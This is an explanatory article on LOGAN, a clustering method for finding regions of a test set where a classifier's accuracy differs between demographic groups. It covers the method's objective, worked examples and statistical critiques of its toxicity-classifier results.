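# LOGAN: Detecting Local Group Bias by Clustering

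## Group bias across a test set and within one region of it

LOGAN is a method for finding regions of a test set where a machine-learning model works much better for one demographic group than for another, even when its overall scores for the two groups are similar. The name loosely abbreviates "local group bias detection". Jieyu Zhao and Kai-Wei Chang of the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced it in *LOGAN* (2020), a short paper at EMNLP, a major natural language processing conference (main conference proceedings, pages 1968–1977).

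LOGAN needs a trained model and a *test set*, which consists of examples that the model was not trained on and whose correct answers are known. *Accuracy* is the share of those examples that the model gets right. If each example belongs to one of two demographic groups, an auditor can compute accuracy for each group, and the absolute difference is the *performance gap* (Zhao and Chang call it the "bias score"). *Global group bias* is a gap above a chosen threshold over the whole test set, and *local group bias* is a gap above that threshold among test examples that resemble one another. The auditor measures resemblance using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image so that similar items lie close together.

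Researchers had mostly studied fairness at one of two levels. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave the classic statement of *individual fairness*, the principle that people who are similar for a given task should get similar treatment. A classifier $M$ assigns each person $x$ a probability distribution over outcomes, and a metric $d$ gives the distance between any two people. The classifier is fair if $D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y)$ for every pair, where $D$ is a distance between distributions. Under the simplest choice of $D$, if two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

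*Group fairness* compares averages instead. One version, statistical parity, requires the people a classifier accepts to have the same demographic make-up as the population. Dwork and colleagues gave examples in which parity holds but the outcome is still blatantly unfair to individuals. Zhao and Chang point out that a classifier could also satisfy parity by selecting the right candidates in one group and picking at random in the other, so long as the acceptance rates match. This is a reason to compare how well the model performs on each group, as they do.

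Local group bias draws on both group and individual fairness, since it compares group averages but only among similar items. The connection to individual fairness is fairly loose, because Dwork and colleagues wanted a task-specific similarity metric that was public and open to dispute, perhaps one imposed by a regulator, while LOGAN measures distances in whatever embedding the auditor has available.

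### The two motivating examples

Zhao and Chang's first example is a toxicity classifier, which flags abusive or rude online comments. The groups are defined by whom a comment mentions, not by who wrote it. The comments come from Civil Comments, a platform that closed in 2017 and made about 1.8 million of them public. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), annotators tagged some 450,000 of these by answering questions such as which races or genders a comment refers to. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) had introduced a large test set with such identity labels, and metrics for the different ways a classifier's scores can vary between groups.

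The classifier's accuracy differs by 4.8 points between comments that mention white people and comments that mention black people. This overall gap seems modest, and some of it may be due to chance, because two groups formed at random already differ by 2.4 points. The gap is 19 points among comments that contain the word "racist", which an audit that measured only the overall gap would miss.

The 19-point figure would be more convincing with a random-split baseline of its own. Comments containing a particular word are a small part of the test set, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. Zhao and Chang don't report how many such comments there are or what gap a random split of them would show.

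The second example comes from earlier work by Zhao, Chang and colleagues. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2017) studied models that label what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. In the training images of cooking, the cook was a man 33% of the time, but the trained model predicted a man only 16% of the time, exaggerating the imbalance in its data. Zhao and Chang add that a model of this kind is more likely to predict "man" when the cook wears a chef hat, so the overall bias towards women reverses among those images.

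The chef-hat example is a good illustration but weak evidence. Zhao and Chang give no numbers for the claim, and the 2017 paper does not report it. The claim also concerns which label the model tends to produce, whereas LOGAN measures how often the label is correct. A model could label most cooks in chef hats as men and be correct each time, if most of them are men.

### The formal definition

Let $f$ be the model and $A_1$ and $A_2$ the test examples of the two groups. Let $P_f(S)$ be the model's performance on a set of examples $S$. This will usually be accuracy here, though the definition also allows other measures, such as the false positive rate. Now pick a centre $c$, a point in the space where the examples lie, and keep only the examples near it:

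$$A_1^c = \{x \in A_1 : \lVert x - c\rVert^2 < \gamma\}, \qquad A_2^c = \{x \in A_2 : \lVert x - c\rVert^2 < \gamma\}$$

The threshold $\gamma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Because it bounds the squared distance, the radius is $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The model has local group bias around $c$ if

$$|P_f(A_1^c) - P_f(A_2^c)| > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap that the auditor cares about. Suppose a neighbourhood holds 40 comments that mention white people, 34 of them correctly classified, and 30 that mention black people, 21 of them correctly classified. The accuracies are 85% and 70%, and with $\epsilon$ at 5 points the 15-point gap counts as local group bias. Drop the restriction to a neighbourhood and the same inequality defines global group bias.

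The definition describes one neighbourhood but does not specify how to find it. LOGAN divides the whole test set into clusters, using a procedure that favours tight clusters with large performance gaps between groups. In practice, its regions are therefore clusters rather than balls of a fixed radius.

### Why neither kind of bias implies the other

A model can have either global or local bias without the other. Two invented cases show this, each with two regions and two groups, A and B.

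| Case | Group | Accuracy in region 1 | Accuracy in region 2 | Share of the group's items in region 1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| First | B | 70% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Second | A | 90% | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| Second | B | 90% | 60% | 20% | 66% |

In the first case, the model is 20 points better for A in one region and 20 points better for B in the other. The regions are equal in size, so the differences cancel and the global gap is zero. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, using only demographic categories. Their hypothetical classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women. Men and women each receive positive labels half the time, as do black people and white people, but black women never receive one. Kearns and colleagues form subgroups by combining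 protected attributes such as race and gender, whereas Zhao and Chang form them from the content of the examples.

The second case is the opposite, with a global gap but no local gap in either region. The model is 90% accurate for both groups on the easy items in region 1 and 60% accurate for both on the hard items in region 2. But 80% of A's items are easy, compared with 20% of B's, so A's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84% and B's is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%, a global gap of 18 points.

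A little algebra covers both cases. Write $w_A(r)$ for the share of A's items that fall in region $r$ and $a_A(r)$ for the accuracy on them, and likewise for B. Then the difference in overall accuracy is

$$\sum_r w_A(r)\,[a_A(r) - a_B(r)] \;+\; \sum_r [w_A(r) - w_B(r)]\,a_B(r).$$

The first sum adds the local differences with their signs, so they can cancel. The second sum arises only because the groups have different mixes of items. In the first case both sums are zero, and in the second case the second sum accounts for all 18 points.

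The second case is probably common in real data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyse it as covariate shift, where the groups differ in their input features $X$ but the relation between $X$ and the correct answer is the same for both. Even the best possible predictor will then usually have unequal average performance across the groups, although its expected performance at any given $X$ is equal. They propose a controlled comparison, which reweights the whole population to match one group's mix of inputs and compares the resulting score with that group's own. In the invented case, the population reweighted to A's mix scores 84%, exactly what A scores, so the mix explains the gap. When Pfohl and colleagues applied this to US census data, differences in $X$ explained much of the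 variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income, but generally not for predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

A global gap can still be harmful when there are no local gaps. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a comparison that controls for $X$ cannot distinguish an unavoidable difference from a badly fitted model. Suppose the "hard" items are hard only because the developers collected few training examples like them, and most of these items concern group B. Accuracy within the region is equally poor for both groups, so the local gap is zero, but most of the errors there affect group B. An auditor who looked only for local gaps would pass this model.

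### How small a region may be

As written, the definition sets no minimum size for a neighbourhood. A neighbourhood could therefore contain just two nearby comments, a correctly classified one that mentions white people and a misclassified one that mentions black people. Accuracy would then be 100% for one group and 0% for the other, a gap of 100 points. Almost any model that makes mistakes will have such a pair somewhere, so almost every imperfect model would have extreme local group bias, and the term would not distinguish between them.

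Kearns and colleagues faced the same problem in a more general form. They note that nobody can demand fairness for every conceivable subgroup, because one could always define a subgroup after the fact as the people the classifier got wrong. As part of their remedy, they multiply the size of a disparity by the share of the population it affects and limit the product. Two comments out of 10,000 are a share of 0.0002, so even the largest possible disparity between them and everyone else gives a product of at most 0.0002.

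Zhao and Chang consider only clusters with at least 20 examples from each group. This minimum rules out the two-comment region, but it gives little protection against chance differences when the threshold is 5 points. With 20 examples in a group, one additional mistake lowers that group's accuracy by 5 points. If the model's true accuracy were 80% for both groups, the difference in accuracy between two samples of 20 would still have a standard deviation of about 13 points.

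Local group bias can instead be treated as a claim about all the comments that might fall in the region, not just those in the test set. The measured gap is then an estimate, and new examples can show it to be wrong. This seems the better reading, since an auditor wants to know how the model will behave on comments it has yet to receive. It also makes the rest of Kearns and colleagues' remedy relevant: restricting attention to a structured family of subgroups. They prove that if the dataset is large relative to the family's complexity, measured disparities will be close to the true ones for every subgroup in the family at once. Balls around a centre form a structured family, but its complexity grows with the number of dimensions, and text embeddings often have hundreds. With a few hundred examples, the guarantee is very weak.

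### Evidence from newer models

Work on more recent systems supports LOGAN's premise that totals can hide local differences. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) examined 29 versions of CLIP, a type of model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space. They used clustering to sort photographs of people into five recognisable groups, such as sports scenes and pictures with guitars, and measured how unevenly each model matched images of men and women to their captions. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on the guitar pictures. Across the models, the rank correlation between overall gender bias and bias on guitar pictures was −0.12, or almost no relation, but for watermarked photographs it was 0.59. These correlations may understate how closely overall and local bias agree, because the groups could be as small as 100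 images and noisy local measurements would weaken the correlations.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) avoids part of that problem by changing one detail at a time. Eleven large language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read transcripts of emergency calls and assigned each a priority on a five-point scale. Each of the 15 scenarios had two versions that differed only in a demographic cue. Each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, for 19,800 answers in all. The audit measures the shift in average priority between the two versions, not a gap in accuracy, because it does not judge which priority was correct.

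The overall average size of the shift was nearly the same in the two languages, 0.133 levels in English and 0.128 in Mandarin. Gender cues had about twice the effect in Mandarin (0.154 against 0.079) and racial cues about twice the effect in English (0.109 against 0.055), so the differences largely offset each other in the average. The direction of the effect could also vary between scenarios. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about a bag left in a subway station by 0.385 levels on average, but lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233.

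The clearest difference was between types of call. In the six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the models assigned the same priority almost regardless of the cue, with an average shift of 0.015 levels. In the nine scenarios where the right response was unclear, the average shift was 0.207 levels, and these nine accounted for all 34 shifts of half a level or more.

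## How LOGAN builds its clusters

LOGAN finds its clusters by adapting *K-Means*, a standard algorithm that uses only the positions of points to divide them into $k$ clusters, keeping each point close to its cluster's mean. LOGAN also uses each example's group and whether the model got it right.

### K-Means

Each point is the embedding of one test example. The auditor chooses $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres. It then alternates between two steps:

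1. **Assignment:** put every point in the cluster with the nearest centre.
2. **Update:** move each centre to the mean of the points in its cluster.

The clustering stops when no point changes cluster. Suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6, and the starting centres are 0 and 1. The first assignment puts the point at 0 in one cluster and the other three in the second, whose centre then moves to 4. The point at 1 is now nearer to the centre at 0, so it switches, and the centres move to 0.5 and 5.5. No point switches after that, so the clustering stops.

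*Inertia* is the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres, and lower inertia means tighter clusters. In the example, it falls from 41 to 1. Neither step can raise inertia, so the algorithm eventually stops. However, it may stop at a clustering that small changes cannot improve, even though a very different clustering would have lower inertia. Hamerly and Drake (2014) therefore call this standard procedure "hill-climbing" in *Accelerating Lloyd's Algorithm for k-Means Clustering*.

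The result therefore depends on the starting centres. Zhao and Chang choose them with *k-means++*, which picks the first centre at random from the data and then favours points far from the centres it already has. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the chance of picking a point depends on its contribution to the inertia. In the four-point example, if the first centre is at 0, the squared distances of the other points are 1, 25 and 36. The chance of picking the point at 1, a poor second centre, is then 1 in 62, compared with 1 in 3 if the algorithm picked evenly among the remaining points.

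Even so, K-Means does not always reach the lowest possible inertia. In *Auditing Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning for Health with Severity-based LOGAN*, Ovalle, Dev and colleagues (2022) ran K-Means and LOGAN on hospital records. LOGAN's inertia was 1.18 times that of K-Means when they compared patients with and without private insurance, but 0.86 times when they compared white patients with others. No clustering can have less inertia than the minimum for its number of clusters, so in the second comparison K-Means must have either missed that minimum or ended with fewer clusters than LOGAN.

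### The objective

LOGAN looks for the clustering $C$ that minimises

$$L_c + \lambda L_b, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The first term, $L_c$, is the K-Means loss, which is the inertia. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of example $i$ and $\mu_j$ the centre of cluster $j$, and let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if example $i$ is in cluster $j$ and 0 otherwise. The standard form is

$$L_c = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - \mu_j\rVert^2.$$

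Zhao and Chang print the K-Means loss slightly differently, with $C_{ij}$ inside the distance, as $\lVert C_{ij}x_i - \mu_j\rVert^2$. When $C_{ij}$ is 0, this term becomes $\lVert\mu_j\rVert^2$, the squared distance of the centre from the origin, so the loss includes that amount for every example outside the cluster. Adding the same constant to every embedding could then change the best clustering, although it changes none of the distances between examples. Their formula for the mean also sums over clusters as well as examples, which would give every cluster the same centre. Both are presumably slips in notation, since they call $L_c$ the loss of K-Means.

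The second term measures the accuracy gaps. If $a_{1j}$ and $a_{2j}$ are the accuracies for the two groups in cluster $j$, then

$$L_b = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} (a_{1j} - a_{2j})^2.$$

Because of the minus sign, larger gaps give lower losses, so minimising the total favours large gaps. A cluster with a 20-point gap contributes −0.04. Ovalle and colleagues instead print the condition as $\lambda \le 0$, which is equivalent if their $L_b$ is the gap without the minus sign.

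The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly LOGAN favors larger gaps over lower inertia. At $\lambda = 0$ the second term disappears, leaving the K-Means objective. When $\lambda$ is very large, the similarity of examples within a cluster hardly matters. With two clusters, the best choice would then be to put group A's correctly classified examples and group B's misclassified ones in one cluster, and the rest in the other. If the model gets some examples right and some wrong in each group, both clusters would have a gap of 100 points, whatever the examples are about.

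Zhao and Chang describe $L_b$ as the negative sum of the gaps, but their formula squares each gap first. Squaring favours a few large gaps over many small ones. A pair of clusters with gaps of 30 and 0 points contributes −0.09, while a pair with gaps of 15 points each contributes −0.045. The formula also gives every cluster equal weight, whatever its size. Since one extra error changes a group's accuracy more in a small cluster, large gaps are easiest to produce in small clusters.

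### The procedure

LOGAN starts from k-means++ centres with $k = 10$, then alternates between assigning examples to clusters and updating the centres until the clusters stop changing or it reaches an iteration limit. It then merges small clusters into their closest neighbours until every cluster has at least 20 examples or only five clusters remain. The auditor scores only clusters with at least 20 examples from each group.

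Because the last two rules count different things, a cluster with 25 comments that mention white people and three that mention black people is large enough to avoid merging but has too few of the second kind for an auditor to score. As written, $L_b$ sets no minimum size, so the search could still give a large reward for a gap that rests on those three comments, and an auditor would never see that gap in the results.

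LOGAN works only on test sets that have both group labels and correct answers, but its components can be changed. The embeddings need not come from the model under audit. Zhao and Chang say that other bias metrics, including ones for more than two groups, can replace the accuracy gap, and that other clustering methods can replace K-Means. They mention Gaussian mixture models, which fit overlapping bell-shaped clusters; spectral clustering, which works from a graph of similarities; and DBSCAN, which joins points in dense areas. DBSCAN would not be simple to substitute because it uses a density rule instead of minimising a loss, so it has no obvious $L_c$ to add to $L_b$.

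### How the gaps enter the assignment step

Zhao and Chang write that LOGAN, like K-Means, assigns each example to "its closest cluster" using the current centres. They do not explain how $L_b$ affects this step. If the assignment depended only on distance, $\lambda$ would have no effect, and LOGAN would produce the same clusters as K-Means from the same starting centres. They tuned $\lambda$, so their program presumably uses more than distance.

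The update step needs no change because $L_b$ depends only on which comments each cluster contains, so moving a centre to its cluster's mean minimises $L_c$ without changing $L_b$. Assignment is harder than in K-Means, where the best cluster for a comment depends only on the comment and the centres, so the algorithm can place each comment independently. With $L_b$ in the objective, the best cluster also depends on where the other comments are, because each one affects a group's accuracy in its cluster. Two moves that would each lower the total on their own could therefore raise it if made together.

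One workable rule is to take the examples one at a time and move each to another cluster whenever that lowers $L_c + \lambda L_b$. Zhao and Chang (2020) do not specify whether LOGAN does this, and the instructions for their released code do not settle it. Users are told to install scikit-learn 0.22.2 and replace some of its clustering files with LOGAN's own, including a compiled one called `_k_means_fast_logan.pyx`. Debian's *_k_means.pyx*, a similar file from the older version 0.18, contains the function that assigns points to clusters and computes the inertia, so LOGAN's version may change the assignment step, but this is only a hint. Ovalle and colleagues restated the objective two years later and did not give an assignment rule either.

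### Why λ depends on the data

The two terms are on different scales. $L_b$ lies between $-k$, when every cluster has a gap of 100 points, and 0, when none has a gap. $L_c$ has no fixed upper limit, because it adds up a squared distance for every example. If every example in a test set is duplicated, $L_c$ doubles while $L_b$ stays the same, so $\lambda$ must double to keep the same balance. Multiplying every coordinate of the embedding by 10 multiplies $L_c$ by 100.

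A value of $\lambda$ that works for one test set may therefore be far too weak or too strong for another. The suitable value can also vary between the groups being compared within one test set. Ovalle and colleagues extended LOGAN with a third term that discourages differences in illness severity between the groups in a cluster. On a test set of 309 patients, they searched for the combination of weights that produced the largest gaps. In their sign convention, the chosen $\lambda$ was −70 for private insurance, −30 for diabetes and 0 for patients assigned female at birth. Dividing $L_c$ by the inertia of K-Means on the same data would remove the dependence on sample size and units, but an auditor would still have to decide how much cluster tightness to give up.

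### How the objective can create a gap

A small invented example shows what LOGAN's objective can do with a model that treats both groups alike. Two clusters have fixed centres at 0 and 1 on a line. Each contains four examples from group A and four from group B, and the model gets three of the four right for each group. The accuracy gap between the groups is therefore zero in each cluster and overall.

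Near the boundary between the clusters are two examples from group B. One, at 0.49, is misclassified and belongs to the first cluster. The other, at 0.51, is correctly classified and belongs to the second. Now swap them:

| Cluster | Group A correct | Group B correct before | Group B correct after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre at 0 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 25 points |
| Centre at 1 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 25 points |

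Each of the two examples is now 0.51 from its centre instead of 0.49, so $L_c$ rises by $2 \times (0.51^2 - 0.49^2) = 0.04$. $L_b$ falls from 0 to $-2 \times 0.25^2 = -0.125$. The swap lowers the total when $0.125\lambda > 0.04$, or $\lambda > 0.32$. A rule that moved one example at a time could make a move at a smaller $\lambda$. Moving only the misclassified example raises $L_c$ by 0.02 and lowers $L_b$ by 0.085, so it lowers the total when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.24.

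The model has not changed, and its accuracy is still 75% for both groups. But it now appears to favour group B in one region and group A in the other. The two differences cancel out in the total, which is the pattern LOGAN is designed to find.

The swap barely changes inertia, raising it by about 1% if the other 14 examples have an average squared distance of 0.25 from their centres. An auditor therefore could not conclude that the gaps were real just because LOGAN's clusters were nearly as tight as those of K-Means.

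Larger clusters make the first swap harder but not the later ones. If everything in the example is multiplied by ten, each cluster has 40 examples per group and there are ten pairs to swap. The first swap creates gaps of only 2.5 points and improves the objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds 32. But because the formula squares the gaps, each further swap adds more than the one before, and the tenth improves the objective at any $\lambda$ above about 1.7. At $\lambda = 10$, the search would make no swap if the accuracies were equal, but once group B was 5 points ahead in one cluster and 5 behind in the other, every remaining swap would improve the objective. Chance easily produces differences of that size, since their standard deviation in samples this small is nearly 10 points, so LOGAN's objective can widen a gap that began as noise.

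The same mechanism can also uncover real bias. In the original example, the second cluster already contained another misclassified example from group B. Suppose it is at 0.52, close to the one at 0.49, and both are comments about the same subject. The K-Means boundary had separated them, and the swap brings them together, which may reveal a subject on which the model does badly for group B. Suppose instead that it is at 1.4 and the two comments have nothing in common. $L_c$ still rises by 0.04 and $L_b$ still falls by 0.125. The objective changes by the same amount in both cases, so a low value is not enough to distinguish real local bias from a gap LOGAN created by grouping scattered errors.

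This makes the gaps in LOGAN's clusters harder to interpret than those in K-Means clusters. K-Means does not use the correctness of the model's predictions, so an auditor can apply an ordinary significance test to its clusters, corrected for testing several at once. LOGAN may already have used the errors to choose the clusters, so the same test would find significant gaps too often. A fairer test would use new examples, each assigned to the nearest centre. New comments at 0.49 would then go to the first cluster whether or not the model had classified them correctly, and the gap created by the swap would tend to disappear.

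## What the toxicity and image experiments show

Zhao and Chang tested LOGAN on the toxicity classifier and on a model that recognises objects in photographs. For each, they compared the gaps in LOGAN's clusters with the global gap and with the gaps in ordinary K-Means clusters. Their appendix gives the size of every toxicity cluster and the model's accuracy for each group in it. They did not calculate how large a gap chance alone could produce in clusters of those sizes, but readers can do so from the tables.

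### The toxicity test

The comments come from a competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. According to the *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, they appeared on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017, and the test set holds 97,320 of them. Zhao and Chang started with BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text, and *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, on 204,000 comments labeled for toxicity. These comments remained after they thinned out a training set in which toxic comments were rare.

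The classifier gets 90.2% of the test comments right, but a program that called every comment harmless would be right about 92% of the time if the test set has a similar mix to the full collection. Borkan and colleagues found that 8% of the comments in that collection were toxic.

The audits use only a small part of the test set. The cluster sizes in the appendix add up to 1,398 comments for race (957 that mention white people and 441 that mention black people) and about 3,070 for gender. The model classifies only about 80% of these comments correctly, probably in part because toxicity is more common among them. In Borkan and colleagues' data, 15% of comments that mention men and 14% of those that mention women are toxic.

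Zhao and Chang clustered embeddings from the second-to-last layer of BERT without fine-tuning, so distances depend on general features of the text. They call a cluster biased if its gap is at least 5 points. They ran LOGAN with λ at 1, 5, 10 and 100 and kept the value that gave the most biased clusters. This favors LOGAN in any later comparison of that count with K-Means, which is LOGAN with λ at 0 and so had only one setting.

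The table shows the global results and, for each clustering method, the largest gap in any cluster.

| Groups | Measured on | Accuracy | Gap (points) | AUC | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White / black | All comments | 80.8% / 76.0% | 4.8 | 0.870 / 0.846 | 0.024 |
| White / black | K-Means cluster | 75.9% / 53.8% | 22.1 | 0.836 / 0.679 | 0.157 |
| White / black | LOGAN cluster | 76.7% / 55.2% | 21.5 | 0.844 / 0.691 | 0.153 |
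| Male / female | All comments | 79.8% / 81.6% | 1.8 | 0.896 / 0.924 | 0.028 |
| Male / female | K-Means cluster | 70.2% / 82.8% | 12.6 | 0.828 / 0.922 | 0.094 |
| Male / female | LOGAN cluster | 80.2% / 57.1% | 23.1 | 0.910 / 0.818 | 0.092 |

On race, K-Means found a slightly larger gap than LOGAN did, even though it doesn't use the model's errors. On gender, LOGAN's largest gap is nearly twice that of K-Means, but in the opposite direction. In the K-Means cluster, the model does worse on comments that mention men, while in the LOGAN cluster it does worse on those that mention women. A developer's view of what to fix would therefore depend on which method they used.

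*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the score threshold for calling a comment toxic, and Borkan and colleagues favour it partly because it remains reliable when groups differ in how many of their comments are toxic.

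LOGAN searched for gaps in accuracy, and its advantage on gender disappears on this measure, where its gap is 0.092 against 0.094 for K-Means. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between accuracy and AUC in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They used clustering to sort chest X-rays into 15 subgroups and compared a model's performance on each subgroup with its performance on all the other images. Accuracy differed significantly for 11 of the subgroups, but AUC for only one. The share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61% across the subgroups, which may explain part of the variation in accuracy.

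### What the worst clusters are about

Zhao and Chang ran a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, on the comments in each cluster. The top 20 words in the most biased race cluster LOGAN found include "supremacist", "kkk", "nationalists", "trump" and "bannon". The top words in the least biased cluster are mostly everyday ones such as "people", "like" and "think", though "racist" is on both lists.

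The worst K-Means race cluster has almost the same subject as LOGAN's, and 16 of its 20 words also appear on LOGAN's list. This cluster is probably the paper's best evidence for a real local bias, because K-Means grouped the comments without using the model's errors. Within the cluster, which consists of comments on white supremacy, the model was much less accurate when the comments mentioned black people. The 19-point gap among comments containing "racist" also suggests a local bias, although many of the same comments may contribute to both results.

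The gender clusters are harder to interpret. LOGAN's most and least biased clusters share 14 of their top words, including "abortion", "trump" and "right", so the topic model reveals little about how the most biased cluster differs. The most biased K-Means cluster has more distinctive words, including "priests", "church" and "children".

### How much of the race gaps could be chance

LOGAN's worst cluster for racial bias contains 103 comments that mention white people and 29 that mention black people. The model classified 79 of the first group and 16 of the second correctly, a gap in accuracy of 21.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 2 to 41 points. A standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the model were equally accurate for both groups.

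But this is the largest of eight gaps, and the largest of several will often look unusual. The Bonferroni correction, which Bissoto and colleagues also used, multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, raising it to about 0.18, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. For the worst K-Means cluster, the p-value rises from about 0.02 to 0.20. LOGAN's corrected p-value is still too low, because LOGAN's objective can widen gaps by moving errors between clusters. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) addresses a related problem. Ordinary tests for differences in means between K-Means clusters give too many false positives, because the same data defined the clusters.

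These results don't show that the gap is zero. With only 29 comments in one group, the gap would have had to be about 26 points to remain significant after the correction, so the test could easily have missed a serious bias. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, describe such "resolution limits" for differences in how often a model gives groups a favourable decision. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least six people in a group of ten before their test finds a significant disadvantage.

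Ferrara and colleagues also object to fixed thresholds, which treat small groups like large ones, and the 5-point threshold has this problem. Zhao and Chang randomly split the examples into two groups five times, and chose 5 points because it was close to the average gap plus one standard deviation. They seem to have split the full set of comments, where chance gaps are small. Applying the same rule to each K-Means race cluster separately would give thresholds of roughly 8 to 12 points.

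A 5-point gap is therefore ordinary in clusters this small. Five of the eight K-Means clusters exceeded the threshold. If the model were equally accurate for both groups everywhere, chance alone would put about 3.7 clusters of these sizes over the threshold. If the model had the same 4.8-point gap everywhere, the expected number would be about 4.5.

The more direct question is whether the gaps differ between clusters by more than chance would produce. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows how to estimate this. Sampling noise makes groups look more different than they are, and when difference is measured by the variance, the expected excess is the average sampling variance. By this method, sampling noise accounts for more than half of the variance in the signed gaps across the eight K-Means clusters. The remaining variation has an estimated standard deviation of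 about 6 points, which would matter in practice. But a single test of whether all eight gaps are equal gives a p-value of roughly 0.2, so the data are also compatible with no local variation.

### LOGAN against K-Means on race

Zhao and Chang compare the two methods on race using four numbers.

| | K-Means | LOGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia, relative to K-Means | 1.0 | 1.002 |
| Share of clusters that are biased | 62.5% | 75.0% |
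| Share of comments in biased clusters | 58.2% | 71.8% |
| Average gap in biased clusters (points) | 12.4 | 12.0 |

The paper concludes that LOGAN raises the share of biased clusters "by a large margin" while making the clusters only slightly less tight. But 75% is six of eight clusters, and 62.5% is five of eight.

LOGAN's one-cluster lead over K-Means also depends on a single comment. Its largest race cluster has 338 comments and a gap of 5.3 points by the underlying counts. If the model had been right about one more of the comments there that mention black people, the gap would have been 4.3 points and the two methods would have tied at five clusters. LOGAN would also have fallen behind K-Means on the share of comments, at about 48% against 58%, because that cluster holds 24% of them.

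Later results are mixed. Ovalle and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 10 points, set from 1,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data) plus three standard deviations. LOGAN flagged an average of 22.9% of clusters across 12 ways of dividing hospital patients into two groups, compared with 15.3% for K-Means. When they compared patients with and without diabetes, LOGAN flagged 25.0% of clusters and K-Means flagged 33.3%.

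### The gender clusters

LOGAN has a much clearer lead over K-Means on gender. All seven of its clusters are biased, compared with three of the ten K-Means clusters.

| Cluster | Comments mentioning men | Accuracy | Comments mentioning women | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | 82.9% | 29 | 75.9% | 7.0 |
| 1 | 172 | 78.5% | 41 | 63.4% | 15.1 |
| 2 | 176 | 80.1% | 626 | 85.1% | 5.0 |
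| 3 | 212 | 78.3% | 70 | 64.3% | 14.0 |
| 4 | 294 | 79.6% | 787 | 85.0% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 216 | 78.7% | 52 | 61.5% | 17.2 |
| 6 | 81 | 80.2% | 70 | 57.1% | 23.1 |

LOGAN put 1,413 of the 1,675 comments that mention women into clusters 2 and 4, where the model is right 85% of the time. The other 262 are spread over five clusters, and the model is right on about 63% of them. Accuracy on comments that mention men stays near 80% throughout.

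A 22-point difference between two sets of comments that large is far more than random sorting would produce. LOGAN may have found several subjects on which the model handles comments about women badly. Or it may have grouped misclassified comments about women into clusters with few comments about women, so that each error changed the group's accuracy a lot. The 23.1-point gap has a p-value of about 0.015 in an ordinary significance test, even after correction for seven clusters, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that the errors played no part in forming the clusters.

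Accuracy on comments that mention men weakly suggests that LOGAN is sorting comments rather than isolating difficult subjects. In the K-Means clusters, this accuracy ranges from 70% to 88%, so some regions of the embedding space do seem harder than others. In LOGAN's clusters, it ranges only from 78% to 83%. If LOGAN had isolated difficult subjects, at least some of them would probably be difficult for comments about men as well. However, a bias specific to women could also produce this narrow range, and new comments would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

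The K-Means result on gender is smaller but easier to trust. In the cluster with "priests" and "church" among its top words, the model does 12.6 points worse on the 124 comments that mention men than on the 244 that mention women. The p-value is about 0.005 before correction for ten clusters and about 0.05 after, which makes this the strongest single case of local bias in the toxicity test.

Zhao and Chang specify only one limitation of LOGAN, that cluster sizes can be uneven, and refer readers to these tables. LOGAN's gender clusters range from 151 to 1,081 comments. The imbalance between groups within a cluster probably matters more, because the size of the smaller group largely determines how precisely the gap can be estimated. For example, only 29 of the 274 comments in cluster 0 mention women.

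### Clusters from the fine-tuned model

Zhao and Chang repeated the toxicity analysis with embeddings from the fine-tuned classifier instead of the original BERT. The two methods then differed sharply, with LOGAN flagging eight of nine race clusters and eight of ten gender clusters, and K-Means flagging three of seven and two of ten.

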